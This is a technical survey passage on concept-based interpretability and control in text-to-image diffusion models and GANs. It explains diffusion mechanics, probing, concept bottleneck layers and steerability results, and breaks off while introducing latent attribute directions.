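# Concept-based interpretability and control in text-to-image diffusion models and other image generators

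## How text-to-image models work and what a concept is inside them

A text-to-image model is a computer program that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Most of the models that researchers can study from the inside are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains. In concept-based interpretability, researchers look inside these models for things that people have names for, such as a church, a smile or watercolour painting. Concept-based control uses what they find to steer the model. This work is partly motivated by how poorly prompts steer these models. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *DreamReader*, point out that a tiny change of wording can produce a very different picture, for reasons nobody understands well.

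All of these models are neural networks, which do arithmetic in a sequence of layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces when the model runs is called its activation. The constants in the arithmetic are called weights, and training adjusts them over many examples to bring the output closer to the desired one.

### Learning to remove noise

The usual recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Training takes a real image x₀, picks a random step t between 1 and 1,000, and mixes the image with random noise ε:

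xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last, so the image is slightly grainy at small t and close to pure static at large t. The network receives the mixture xₜ and the step number t, and predicts the noise ε. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the predicted noise and the real noise. This objective includes no term for objects or styles, so if a model develops an internal representation of either, it does so because the representation helps it predict noise.

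Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts with pure noise, has the network predict the noise in it, subtracts a scaled share of that prediction, adds back a little fresh noise and repeats. This takes many steps because the best single guess from pure noise is a blurred average of many possible pictures. Each step narrows down a little further which picture will emerge. The same network, usually called the denoiser, makes the prediction at every step. Ho and colleagues ran all 1,000 steps. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, found a sampling procedure that produces images 10 to 50 times faster, and experiments on the insides of these models now often use 50 steps or fewer.

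### One prompt, from words to picture

The Stable Diffusion models are based on the design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A separate network compresses images into a much smaller grid, the diffusion model's denoiser works on that grid rather than on pixels, and a decoder expands the finished grid into a picture in one pass. For a 512 by 512 pixel picture, the early Stable Diffusion models use a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, about a forty-eighth of the numbers in the full image.

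A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one vector per token. The early Stable Diffusion models use as their encoder the text half of CLIP, a pair of networks trained on captioned images to give a picture and its caption similar vectors.

Those vectors reach the image through cross-attention layers inside the denoiser. Each such layer computes

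Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(Q·Kᵀ / √d) · V

Q, the queries, has one row for each position in the image grid. K and V, the keys and values, have one row for each token of the prompt. Multiplying Q by K gives every position a score for every token. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query vector, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax then turns each position's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the layer uses these weights to mix the values. The weight on "apple" tends to be high where the apple is forming, so that part of the grid receives mostly information from that word. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), the denoiser repeats this at several resolutions and has about 860 million weights, compared with 123 million in the text encoder.

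On its own this influence is often too weak, and nearly every text-to-image system amplifies it by guidance. At each step the denoiser makes two predictions, with and without the prompt, and the sampler combines them:

ε̂ = ε(xₜ, no prompt) + s · [ε(xₜ, prompt) − ε(xₜ, no prompt)]

The bracket isolates the difference the prompt makes. With s = 0 the prompt has no effect, with s = 1 the model follows its ordinary prediction, and with a larger s it overshoots that prediction in the direction of the prompt. A negative s pushes the image away from what the prompt describes, and several concept-control methods use this. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, showed that one network can supply both predictions if training randomly drops the condition for some examples. They also found that more guidance improves individual images but reduces the variety among them. *Generative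 Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Imagen and Stable Diffusion among the systems that adopted the method.

Different steps of generation affect different aspects of the image. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) intervened at different points in the process. Early interventions could rearrange the composition. By the middle steps the composition had settled, but interventions could still change the style. Near the end, they changed only small details of texture. Any method that acts on a concept therefore has to choose when to intervene as well as where in the network.

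### Other designs

The denoiser in the early Stable Diffusion models is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid and then enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail from the first half to the second. A diffusion transformer instead cuts the grid into patches and passes them through a stack of similar blocks, in which each patch can use information from all the others.

Flow matching changes what the network predicts but does not dictate its architecture. In its common form, a straight line connects a sample of noise to an image, and the network learns to predict the velocity along that line, which is the image minus the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and follows the predicted velocity. FLUX, a family of open models that appears often in recent work, combines flow matching with a transformer.

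Much of the older research on concepts used a different kind of generator, the generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator maps a random vector to an image in a single pass, and the discriminator learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. Rombach and colleagues write that GANs sample quickly and produce good-looking images, but are hard to train and tend to miss part of the variety in the data.

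### What counts as a concept

In this field, a concept is anything in an image that people can name and recognise, such as an object (a parachute), an attribute (wearing spectacles), a style (a particular painter's) or an identity (Jack Sparrow). An ordinary diffusion model computes thousands of numbers, called activations, at each layer and step, and none of them is labelled "parachute". Saying that the model represents parachutes means that some pattern in its activations is present when the image contains a parachute and absent when it doesn't. Concept bottleneck layers are an exception, because training assigns specific variables in them to named concepts.

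Researchers want to use such patterns to read concepts, change their strength or remove them. Reading a concept means telling from the activations whether, say, spectacles are present or will appear later in generation. Changing its strength requires an intervention, in which the researcher sets an internal variable by hand during generation so that the same face gains or loses its spectacles, ideally with little off-target change to anything else. Removing it, or concept erasure, means that the model should no longer produce spectacles under any prompt, whereas turning a concept down in one picture doesn't affect the model's ability to draw it in others.

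The effect of even a modest change in strength can depend on the prompt. Prakash and colleagues used about 1,000 paired prompts, with and without spectacles, to train an edit to the cross-attention layers of SDXL-Turbo, a fast variant of a later Stable Diffusion model. The edit worked in the shrinking half of the U-Net for a photo of Simba but worked best in the enlarging half for Jack Sparrow, and it did not work well for some other prompts. They present it as a proof of concept on a handful of prompts.

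### A readable concept may be an unused one

The standard tool for reading concepts from a model's activations is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on those activations to predict whether a concept is present. High accuracy shows that the activations carry the information, but not that later layers use it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, counts this gap among the method's main limitations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) makes the same point and adds that a sufficiently flexible probe can score well on noise. A probe for apples might also succeed by detecting redness, because most of the apples in its training set were red.

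Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, showed that a model may not use information that probes can read from its activations, and may use information that probes read poorly. They studied a small vision model that counts black shapes on a white grid. They probed its activations for the count, and also copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another to see whether the answer changed. In the final layers, probes read the count with more than 90% accuracy from the patches containing objects, yet swapping those patches had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes did poorly on the same patches, but swapping them changed the answer. The model is a classifier with a toy task, not an image generator, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in Stable Diffusion.

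*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, then testing those hypotheses by intervention. Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) did both on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Beyond Surface Statistics*. They trained linear probes on 246 generated images to recover the outline of the main object, and tested them on 371 others using the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between two outlines from 0 to 1. At the last of 15 steps, the probes scored 0.85, compared with at most 0.30 for probes on a copy of the network with random weights. The probes on the trained network had already reached 0.84 by the fifth step, when the picture still looked like static.

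Chen and colleagues then tested whether the activations cause the layout of the image. They shifted the outline horizontally and vertically, adjusted the activations during the first five steps until the probe's output matched the shifted outline, and finished generating the image with the same prompt and starting noise. The objects in the new images overlapped with the shifted outlines at a median of 0.69, against a baseline of 0.46. The match is incomplete, and the outlines came from another neural network, whose errors affect every figure. But the objects must have moved because of the activations, since nothing else was changed. This result covers only the position of objects in a scene, and a style or an identity would need a separate test.

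### How researchers score the images

Three measures recur throughout this literature. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) rates the quality of a whole set of images. Researchers pass real and generated images through Inception-V3, a network for recognising objects, and compare the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

A lower score is better, but the score depends on the reference set. Ho and colleagues obtained 3.17 for one model against its training images and 5.24 against held-out ones. A more basic weakness is that the features come from a network trained to recognise objects. As *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) explains, such a network learns to ignore texture and sharpness, which human viewers notice at once. The score can therefore worsen only slightly when an intervention smears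 the surfaces of objects but leaves them recognisable.

The CLIP score measures how well an image matches its text. CLIP turns each into a vector, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) found that each vector records which attribute belongs to which object, but that comparing the image with the text loses this information. An image of a red apple beside a green pear can therefore score much like one of a green apple beside a red pear against the same caption. *When Cultures Meet* (2025) notes that CLIP also fails to capture negation, which makes it harder to check that a concept is absent. Changes in the score after an intervention can also be ambiguous. The edit that worked best for Jack Sparrow lowered the score from 0.32 to 0.25, but the score alone can't show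 whether the drop came from the added spectacles or from a loss of likeness.

The most direct way to measure whether a concept is present is to run a separate classifier network on the finished image. The rule for counting a concept as present varies with the concept and the study, so detection rates from papers with different rules are not comparable. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts a church as present only if it is the classifier's top answer, an artist's style if the artist's name is among the top ten, and some other objects if a vision-language model answers yes to a direct question.

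These classifiers do worst on the images that matter most here, those from models that have undergone concept erasure. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept erasure, compared three of them with human labels. All three did well on ordinary output from Stable Diffusion 1.4 but lost much of their accuracy on images from erased models. A classifier may even report a concept as absent because the image is ruined. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a nudity detector that classified images as safe because strong guidance had reduced them to noise.

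### The models under study

Reading or changing an activation requires the model's weights, so research concentrates on models with published weights. Concept erasure is usually tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4. SDXL, released with code and weights (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*), has a second text encoder and a U-Net three times larger than its predecessors'. FLUX uses flow matching and replaces the U-Net with a transformer. Lakhani, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Methodologies for Diffusion Model Interpretability*, reviewed 81 studies up to March 2025 and found that the vast majority examined U-Nets, although Stable Diffusion had switched to a transformer with version 3. Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, still ran their main experiments on Stable Diffusion 1.5, which has a U-Net, and used a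 diffusion transformer as a second check.

How these models compare with the best closed generators is harder to say. Podell and colleagues called SDXL competitive with the leading closed systems of 2023, but their claim was about output quality and does not extend to the commercial generators of 2026. Outsiders can send prompts to a closed generator and score the images, but they cannot probe its activations or intervene on them, so no outsider has tested whether it organises its concepts as Stable Diffusion does.

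## Concept bottleneck layers in image generators

Researchers can build a concept bottleneck layer into an image generator instead of probing a finished model for concepts. For example, they can choose a variable to represent spectacles before training, and then train the model to use it when generating faces. The idea comes from the concept bottleneck models that Koh and colleagues introduced for classification in 2020. One part of the network predicts a list of named concepts from an image, and a second part predicts the label from that list. A bird classifier might first predict that the wings are black and the belly white, and then predict the species from those features. Anyone who spots a mistake in the list can correct it and see whether the label changes.

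Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, adapted the concept bottleneck layer to image generators. A list of concepts that can identify a bird doesn't specify everything needed to draw one, such as its pose, the background and the lighting. They therefore let one part of the layer, the unknown channel, carry information that the listed concepts don't cover.

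### How the layer works

The layer sits partway through the generator. Everything before it turns the input into an activation h. From h, a small network computes two vectors for each named concept: w⁺, which stands for the concept being present, and w⁻, which stands for its absence. Another small network takes both vectors and predicts the probability ĉ that the concept is present. The layer then mixes the two:

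w = ĉ · w⁺ + (1 − ĉ) · w⁻

This part of the design comes from concept embedding models, a type of classifier from 2022. A vector for each concept can keep detail that a single number would lose, such as how wide a smile is. The unknown channel adds one unlabeled vector. The layer joins all the vectors end to end and passes them to the rest of the generator.

Suppose the vectors for "smiling" in one face are w⁺ = (1, 0) and w⁻ = (0, 1), and the predicted probability of smiling is 0.2. The layer outputs 0.2 · (1, 0) + 0.8 · (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.8), which is mostly the vector for not smiling. To make the face smile, a researcher replaces the 0.2 with 1, and the output becomes (1, 0). The vectors for the other concepts and the unknown channel don't change. The later layers must still turn the new vector into a smile, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee.

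Training minimises the sum of three losses:

L = L_task + α · L_concept + β · L_orth

The task loss is whatever the generator would minimise anyway, which for a diffusion model is the error in predicting noise. The concept loss compares the predicted probability with a human label c, which is 1 if the concept is in the training image and 0 if it isn't. For each concept it equals −[c · log ĉ + (1 − c) · log(1 − ĉ)], so it is large when the layer is confidently wrong. The orthogonality loss averages, over the k named concepts, the size of the cosine between each concept's vector and the unknown vector u:

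L_orth = (1/k) · Σ |cos(wᵢ, u)|

It is meant to stop the unknown channel from duplicating the named concepts. If that channel still encoded "not smiling" after a researcher had set smiling to 1, the later layers would receive contradictory information.

In the diffusion model, Ismail and colleagues placed the layer after the middle block of the U-Net, where the grid is smallest. The layer runs at every step of generation, but the U-Net's shortcuts bypass it, so some of the information that shapes the picture never passes through a named concept. They also built the layer into models without these shortcuts, namely GANs, where it supplies the generator's input, and variational autoencoders (VAEs), which compress an image into a short random code and decode it again.

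### The first measurements

Ismail and colleagues introduced a measure for testing interventions, which this literature calls steerability. They trained classifiers on real images and required each to reach at least 98% accuracy on images it had not seen. For each concept, they generated images until the classifier had marked 1,000 as lacking it. They then regenerated these images from the same random inputs with the concept turned on, and counted how many of the new images showed it.

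The main datasets were CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces with labels for 40 attributes, and CUB, a collection of bird photographs. On the eight most evenly balanced CelebA attributes, the diffusion model with a bottleneck reached a steerability of 13.8%, meaning it failed in roughly 86 cases out of 100. Classifier-free guidance, the technique that amplifies prompts in most text-to-image systems, reached 7.15%. Classifier guidance, which pushes each denoising step along the gradient of a separate classifier, reached 6.8%. The GAN version of the bottleneck reached 25.6%, and the VAE version reached 16.3%. When the diffusion model had to learn all 40 attributes, its score fell only slightly, to 12.6%.

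Ismail and colleagues describe the bottleneck as up to ten times as effective as standard conditioning, citing the bird results for diffusion models and VAEs, but their figures for birds give ratios between about five and nine. Success rates also varied widely between concepts, which the averages don't show. With the bottleneck GAN, turning on "male" worked 53.7% of the time, but opening the mouth worked only 8.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% for a conventional conditional GAN.

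They also removed parts of the design one at a time, but only in the GAN. Steerability on the eight attributes fell from 25.6% to 11.0% without the concept loss, to 19.9% without the orthogonality loss, and to 16.5% without the unknown channel. The last result is surprising because removing the unknown channel might be expected to give the named concepts more control. Without that channel, the vectors for smiling or lipstick likely have to encode pose and background too, which makes them less specific.

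Removing the unknown channel also made image quality much worse, raising the FID to 44.1. The complete bottleneck models scored between 8.2 and 9.3 on CelebA, within 0.2 of the same generators without a bottleneck. The layer therefore barely affects FID, but only because a large share of the picture can pass through a channel that nobody can interpret. The ablations did not cover the diffusion model, so the size of that share in that model is unknown.

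Their most ambitious model learned 155 concepts, covering artistic styles, famous people and fictional characters, from a curated part of LAION Aesthetics, a set of web images chosen for their visual appeal. Each concept had at least 2,500 images, and training took 240 GPU-hours. The published pictures show that an intervention can change the artistic style while keeping the subject much the same, but there is no steerability figure for this model to show how often this works.

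### Reading the probabilities

The predicted probabilities also show what the generator is about to draw. A high probability doesn't establish that the concept was important to the picture, although Ismail and colleagues treat it as a sign that it was. A probability of 0.9 for smiling means that the layer predicts a smile, and the low steerability figures suggest that changing this number often doesn't change the picture. Probes have the same limitation, because a model may not use the information that can be read from it, but here the variable at least lies on the path to the image.

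They checked the link by setting two concepts in each of 50 random images and judging the results by eye. The pictures matched the settings 87% of the time for a VAE trained on faces and 96% of the time for a diffusion model trained on coloured digits. The VAE's steerability for the same two concepts, "male" and "smiling", was below 20%, probably because the steerability test excludes images that already match the setting, while the random images included some.

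The layer may be more useful for finding faulty training data. In one experiment, researchers swapped the labels for two painters, Thomas Kinkade and Van Gogh, and added 1,000 pictures of full cups labeled "empty". After training, turning on the Kinkade concept produced Van Gogh's style, and turning on "empty" produced cups with water in them. Because each error was tied to a named variable, a developer would know which labels to inspect. Stable Diffusion XL, fine-tuned on the same cups, also produced cups with water when prompted for an empty cup, but gave no comparable clue to the cause. But the researchers had planted these errors, and the test model had only four concepts to check.

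### Whether the baselines were strong

The 7% score for classifier-free guidance is surprisingly low. Stable Diffusion uses the same method to follow prompts, and it succeeds more than one time in ten when prompted for a smiling woman. Ismail and colleagues do not report the guidance strength they used, and a weak setting could explain the low score.

Carballo-Castro, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Interpretable Capabilities with Concept-Enhanced Diffusion and Prototype Networks*, used classifier-free guidance for much the same purpose. They learned a vector for each concept, averaged the vectors of the concepts they wanted, and added the average to the signal that encodes the denoising step. Some versions could also exclude a concept, by reversing its vector or learning a separate one for its absence. They trained on a bird dataset with 112 concepts and an animal dataset with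 85, and state that the requested concepts appear in all the generated images. Black wings, present in 41.4% of the training images, came out better than yellow wings, present in 6.4%. The evidence is sample images without a count, so it can't be compared with a percentage, but it does suggest that guidance can handle many yes-or-no concepts at once.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) provides firmer evidence for classifier guidance. Its baseline on CelebA, a recent classifier-guided editing method whose strength had been tuned, produced the target attribute in 99.8% of images. The task was different, since it involved editing existing photographs, and the example images for this comparison all involve smiles. Even so, the difference in task alone cannot explain a gap between 6.8% and 99.8%. The advantage that Ismail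 and colleagues found is therefore over weak versions of guidance, and may not hold against well-tuned ones.

### Adding a bottleneck to a finished generator

Training a generator from scratch around a concept list takes a lot of compute and requires labelled images. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni, Yan and colleagues (2025) avoided both by freezing an existing generator and inserting a small trainable network, called a concept-bottleneck autoencoder, partway through it. The encoder turns the activation h into scores for the named concepts plus 40 unlabelled numbers, which serve as the unknown channel. The decoder rebuilds an activation h′ from these values, and the rest of the frozen generator continues from h′.

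The autoencoder has to meet several goals at once, and each has its own losses:

- *Reconstruction.* One loss is the squared difference between h and h′. Another is the squared difference between the image that the generator makes from h and the one it makes from h′. Together they keep the inserted network from spoiling the picture.
- *Concepts.* A separate classifier labels the generated image, and a cross-entropy loss trains the encoder to predict those labels from h. No real images or human labels enter at this stage, although the classifier itself may have needed them.
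- *Interventions.* During training the program picks a concept at random and changes it in the encoder's output. One loss checks whether the classifier finds the intended concepts in the resulting image. Another passes the altered activation back through the encoder and checks whether the encoder finds them too.

Each yes-or-no concept has one score for "present" and one for "absent". The intervention swaps these two scores to turn the concept on or off, so there is no strength to choose.

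In diffusion models, activations at high noise levels give too little indication of the final picture for the encoder to predict concepts, so Kulkarni and colleagues trained and used the autoencoder only at timesteps below 400 out of 1,000. Generation counts down from 1,000, so the original model works alone for the first 60% of the process, and generation passes through the named concepts only after that. Experiments by Tinaz and colleagues on Stable Diffusion suggest that much of the composition has settled by then, though the concepts can still affect details such as a smile or a hairstyle.

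They also tried a more forceful intervention that bypasses the decoder. The program searches for a small change δ to the activation that makes the encoder predict the desired concepts, instead of swapping scores. It takes 50 gradient steps and limits each component of δ to 0.1. The method comes from adversarial attacks, in which a tiny change to an image makes a classifier mislabel it. The encoder might similarly predict a smile that isn't in the picture, so it matters that a different, more accurate classifier scores the final images.

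Since this search never uses the decoder, Kulkarni and colleagues built a version without one, the concept controller, which is just the encoder trained with the concept loss alone. They do not consider it a bottleneck, because the image no longer depends on the predicted concepts. The controller's success raises the question of how much the bottleneck contributes.

The table below gives the steerability of diffusion models, in percent. The first three rows come from Ismail and colleagues, and the rest come from Kulkarni and colleagues.

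| Method | CelebA, 8 concepts | CelebA, 40 concepts | CUB, 10 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 7.15 | 5.1 | 2.7 |
| Classifier guidance | 6.8 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| Bottleneck trained with the generator | 13.8 | 12.6 | 14.8 |
| Concept-bottleneck autoencoder | 23.1 | 23.6 | 25.8 |
| Autoencoder with optimised interventions | 37.5 | 36.2 | 37.3 |
| Concept controller | 41.8 | 41.3 | 45.4 |

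The two halves of the table are not strictly comparable, so the apparent progression should be read with caution. Kulkarni and colleagues could not reproduce the earlier results with the code that Ismail and colleagues had released, so they copied the published figures, including those for guidance. On CelebA, they also averaged over 16 targets, turning each of the eight attributes both on and off, whereas Ismail and colleagues only turned concepts on. The autoencoder beats the earlier diffusion bottleneck on all five attributes that have individual figures. With GANs, it does worse on "male" (35.0% against 53.7%) and slightly worse on wavy hair, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all concepts.

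Their comparison of image quality has a clearer mismatch. It is labelled CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution set of faces, but the FID scores it gives for the earlier method (9.1) and its base model (9.0) are those Ismail and colleagues reported for CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels. The reference images differ, so these scores cannot be ranked against the new ones.

The comparison within the new method is sound. On a GAN trained on CelebA-HQ, inserting the autoencoder worsened the FID from 7.66 to 9.52, while the controller left it at 7.65 even after interventions. There is no such figure for the diffusion models, but Kulkarni and colleagues noticed that optimised interventions on them gave poorer pictures than the autoencoder's own. The higher steerability in the last rows of the table may therefore have come with somewhat reduced image quality.

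Freezing the generator saves a great deal of computation. For a diffusion model of faces at 256 by 256 pixels, the reported training times are 29.5 GPU-hours for the autoencoder and 8.3 for the controller, against 240 for training from scratch. Using fewer human labels, however, made the autoencoder less steerable. With a GAN on CelebA-HQ, its steerability was 40.3% when a classifier trained on human labels supplied the concepts, but 20.6% when CLIP supplied them from the concept names alone. Tuning CLIP on 128 labelled images raised this only to 21.5%, though it raised steerability with optimised interventions from 29.2% to 38.7%. In the GAN built by Ismail and colleagues, by contrast, labelling about 20% of the training images gave the same steerability as labelling all of them.

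### Why interventions fail so often

Errors by the scoring classifier do not explain the low steerability figures. Kulkarni and colleagues showed paid raters about 100 images per concept and method and asked which ones contained the concept. For changing a face to female with the autoencoder, steerability was 17.0% according to the classifier and 17.7% according to the raters. For smiling, the figures were 65.9% and 77.3%. The classifier therefore undercounted smiles somewhat, but most attempts to change gender did fail. This test covered one GAN and two easily recognised concepts.

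Another possible explanation is that none of the three losses Ismail and colleagues used in the original training tests an intervention. The later layers learn to work with probabilities that agree with the rest of the activation, but at test time they receive a vector for smiling while the rest of the activation still represents a serious face. The autoencoder's intervention losses address this problem. When labels came from CLIP, adding both losses raised steerability from 6.5% to 20.6%. With labels from the supervised classifier, steerability rose only from 38.7% to 40.3%, so good labels seem to achieve most of the same effect without these losses.

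The strength of the push also matters. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the basic intervention can't overshoot in the way that guidance does. Oueslati and colleagues combined the two. They trained a diffusion model on CelebA with a bottleneck in the middle of its U-Net, feeding the true concept labels into the layer during training. At generation time they computed the noise prediction twice, once with the concepts c′ that they wanted and once with those that the layer inferred by itself, and extrapolated:

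ε̂ = (1 + w) · ε(xₜ, c′) − w · ε(xₜ, inferred concepts)

Here w sets the strength, and they settled on w = 3. The edits succeeded in 97.9% of cases. They present this as the first concept bottleneck inside a diffusion U-Net, although Ismail and colleagues had put one there in 2024. The result shows that a bottleneck in a diffusion model can reliably produce a named change, at least for a common attribute such as a smile. Because the labels, the guidance and the use of existing photographs all differ from the earlier work, it doesn't show which of these changes made the difference.

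Interventions can fail when they require a rare combination of attributes. When Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, their model succeeded in 1.3% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the classifier-guided baseline. CelebA contains hardly any bearded women, and the model had learned which attributes occur together. The researchers consider the low success rate a strength because the baseline's beards looked pasted on, but for someone who wants control, the intervention failed. The learned correlations may also lower the ordinary steerability scores. For example, turning on lipstick alone in a face that the other variables specify as male requires a combination that is rare in the training images.

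### Bottleneck leakage and incomplete lists

A named variable is only informative if its concept isn't also encoded elsewhere in the layer, a problem called bottleneck leakage. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also encodes gender. Changing the variable affects the output exactly as its numerical contribution predicts, but the label describes only part of what has changed. The same problem arises in an image generator if the unknown channel also encodes smiling. When a researcher sets the smile variable to 1, the unknown channel still indicates 0.

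The orthogonality loss is a partial remedy. Removing it lowered the GAN's steerability by 5.7 percentage points, which suggests that it helps. But two vectors can have a cosine of zero and still be dependent. If the earlier example had a third coordinate, the smiling vectors could be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the unknown vector could be (0, 0, 1) for every smiling face and (0, 0, −1) for every other face. The cosine would always be zero, which fully satisfies the loss, but the unknown vector would still show whether the face is smiling.

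Madsen and colleagues use a stricter penalty in their language model. It measures whether the known and unknown parts of the representation rise and fall together across a batch of examples, and it would catch the case just described. It detects only linear relationships, so it could miss more complicated ones. They also use a training schedule that often replaces the predicted concept labels with the true ones, so that extra information encoded in the predictions is less useful to the model.

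Kulkarni and colleagues don't explicitly penalize information about named concepts in the unlabelled numbers. They argue that their intervention losses discourage it indirectly, because the unlabelled numbers stay fixed while a concept changes, so any trace of the concept in them would work against the intended image. That is plausible, but they didn't measure how much of this information remained. Ismail and colleagues acknowledge bottleneck leakage as a limitation and suggest borrowing from GlanceNets, an earlier VAE design that also separates the named concepts from one another. Their own loss separates the named concepts only from the unknown channel.

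The unknown channel exists because no list of concepts is complete, and without it the FID was 44.1. However, everything missing from the list stays uninterpreted. To interpret some of it, Kulkarni and colleagues generated 5,000 faces and collected the ten images that most activated each of the 40 unlabelled numbers. One number corresponded to earrings and another to sunglasses, neither of which was on their list. Researchers name the features of sparse autoencoders in much the same way, after training. Ten images are limited evidence for a name, though, and they do not show whether changing the number would add or remove sunglasses.

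The other obvious response is to add more concepts. In Kulkarni and colleagues' GAN, going from 8 concepts to 40 made almost no difference to steerability on the original eight, so the layer can evidently hold dozens of attributes. But even 40 facial attributes don't cover the background, the lighting or the person's identity.

### Off-target change

Steerability measures only whether the requested concept appears, so adding a smile to a face scores the same whether or not the hair colour also changes. Kulkarni and colleagues list this as a limitation. They had no automatic way to detect changes outside the named concepts, and judged that an unbiased human test would be difficult and expensive. In their pictures, hair or skin colour sometimes changed when they pushed a concept beyond its normal range, and some interventions on the diffusion model altered the hairstyle.

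High steerability is only meaningful if the rest of the image stays the same, because off-target changes can also raise the score. The eight CelebA attributes in the main test were chosen for balance, so each is present in roughly half of the images. A generator that discarded the saved noise and drew a new face at random would show the requested attribute nearly half of the time. It would beat every diffusion result in the table above without any control over the concept.

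Oueslati and colleagues did measure this, because they wanted to make counterfactual images, which are meant to show the smallest change that would alter a classifier's prediction, such as adding a smile to a face. They add a moderate amount of noise to a photograph, then denoise it with the new concept turned on. A mask computed from the gradient of the concept prediction restricts the edit to the regions that matter most for the concept. Inside those regions the bottleneck and guidance determine the noise prediction, and everywhere else the model steers the image back towards the original photograph.

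The average pixel difference between original and edited images was 0.0156, compared with 0.0227 for the classifier-guided baseline. A face detector failed on 2.4% of the edited images against 3.8% for the baseline, which indicates fewer badly damaged faces. The smaller pixel changes evidently did not preserve identity better. Measured with a face-recognition network, the edits preserved the person's identity in 94.5% of cases, slightly below the baseline's 95.1%. Much of the pixel similarity must also come from the mask, which would work with other steering methods.

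Some off-target changes follow from the concepts themselves. When Oueslati and colleagues changed faces from female to male, the model removed make-up but left long hair, since CelebA includes men with long hair. Whether losing the make-up counts as an error depends on what the user meant by "male". The bottleneck has a separate variable for make-up, but keeping it fixed would require the model to generate a man with make-up, one of the rare combinations it tends not to produce.

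### Proteins and language

The layer is not specific to images. Ismail and colleagues, several of whom work in drug discovery, opened their paper with the example of a protein generator in which a biologist could set heat stability or toxicity directly. Their experiments covered only images, so they do not show whether this would work for proteins. The paper describes the layer as a step towards adding interpretable parts to large text-to-image models, not as a replacement for them. All the steerability figures above come from much smaller generators trained on faces or birds.

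The largest test of the idea so far is in language. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs, whose team includes Ismail and Adebayo, described Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion weights. Madsen and colleagues used an automated system to label more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts. The model learns one direction for each of these, along with a much larger number of unnamed directions. Just before predicting a word, it splits its activation h into three parts:

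h = k + u + r

The known part k is the sum of the named directions, each multiplied by a predicted strength between 0 and 1. The unknown part u is the same kind of sum over the unnamed directions, and the residual r is whatever is left. The next step is linear, so each candidate word's score is an exact sum of contributions from individual concepts, the unnamed directions and the residual. An image generator's output can't be broken down this way, because many nonlinear layers follow the bottleneck and the whole network runs again at each denoising step.

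The three parts in the equation always add up to the original activation, so the layer blocks nothing, and a model could in principle put everything into the residual. Madsen and colleagues discourage this by randomly dropping parts of the residual during training, and by training the unknown part to reproduce whatever the true concept labels leave unexplained. They report that models from larger training runs predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the residual. On standard benchmarks, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These are the developers' own evaluations, but they report how much of the output passes through the named concepts and how much goes around them, which the image studies did not.

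## Attribute directions in a generator's internal space

Training a concept bottleneck assigns each concept its own variable. Another line of work assumes that ordinary training has already organised concepts in a usable way, and searches a finished generator for them. If h is an internal state of the generator, researchers look for a fixed vector v that changes one attribute of the picture when they add it:

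h′ = h + m · v

The number m sets how far to move. A positive m might add a smile and a negative m might remove one, and the same v should work for every face. The vector v is called a direction, and adding it during generation is called steering. The method is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a straight line in its activation space. The generator's weights stay fixed, so the same model can edit any number of attributes.

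### Directions in GANs

Researchers first developed this approach with GANs, where the random input vector z is an obvious place to edit. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues introduced InterFaceGAN. They scored GAN-generated faces for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses, then fitted a linear support vector machine for each attribute. This classifier separates two groups of points with a flat boundary, and the attribute's direction is n, the unit vector perpendicular to that boundary. The edit z′ = z + m · n moves a face's vector m units in that direction, for example from "young" towards "old".

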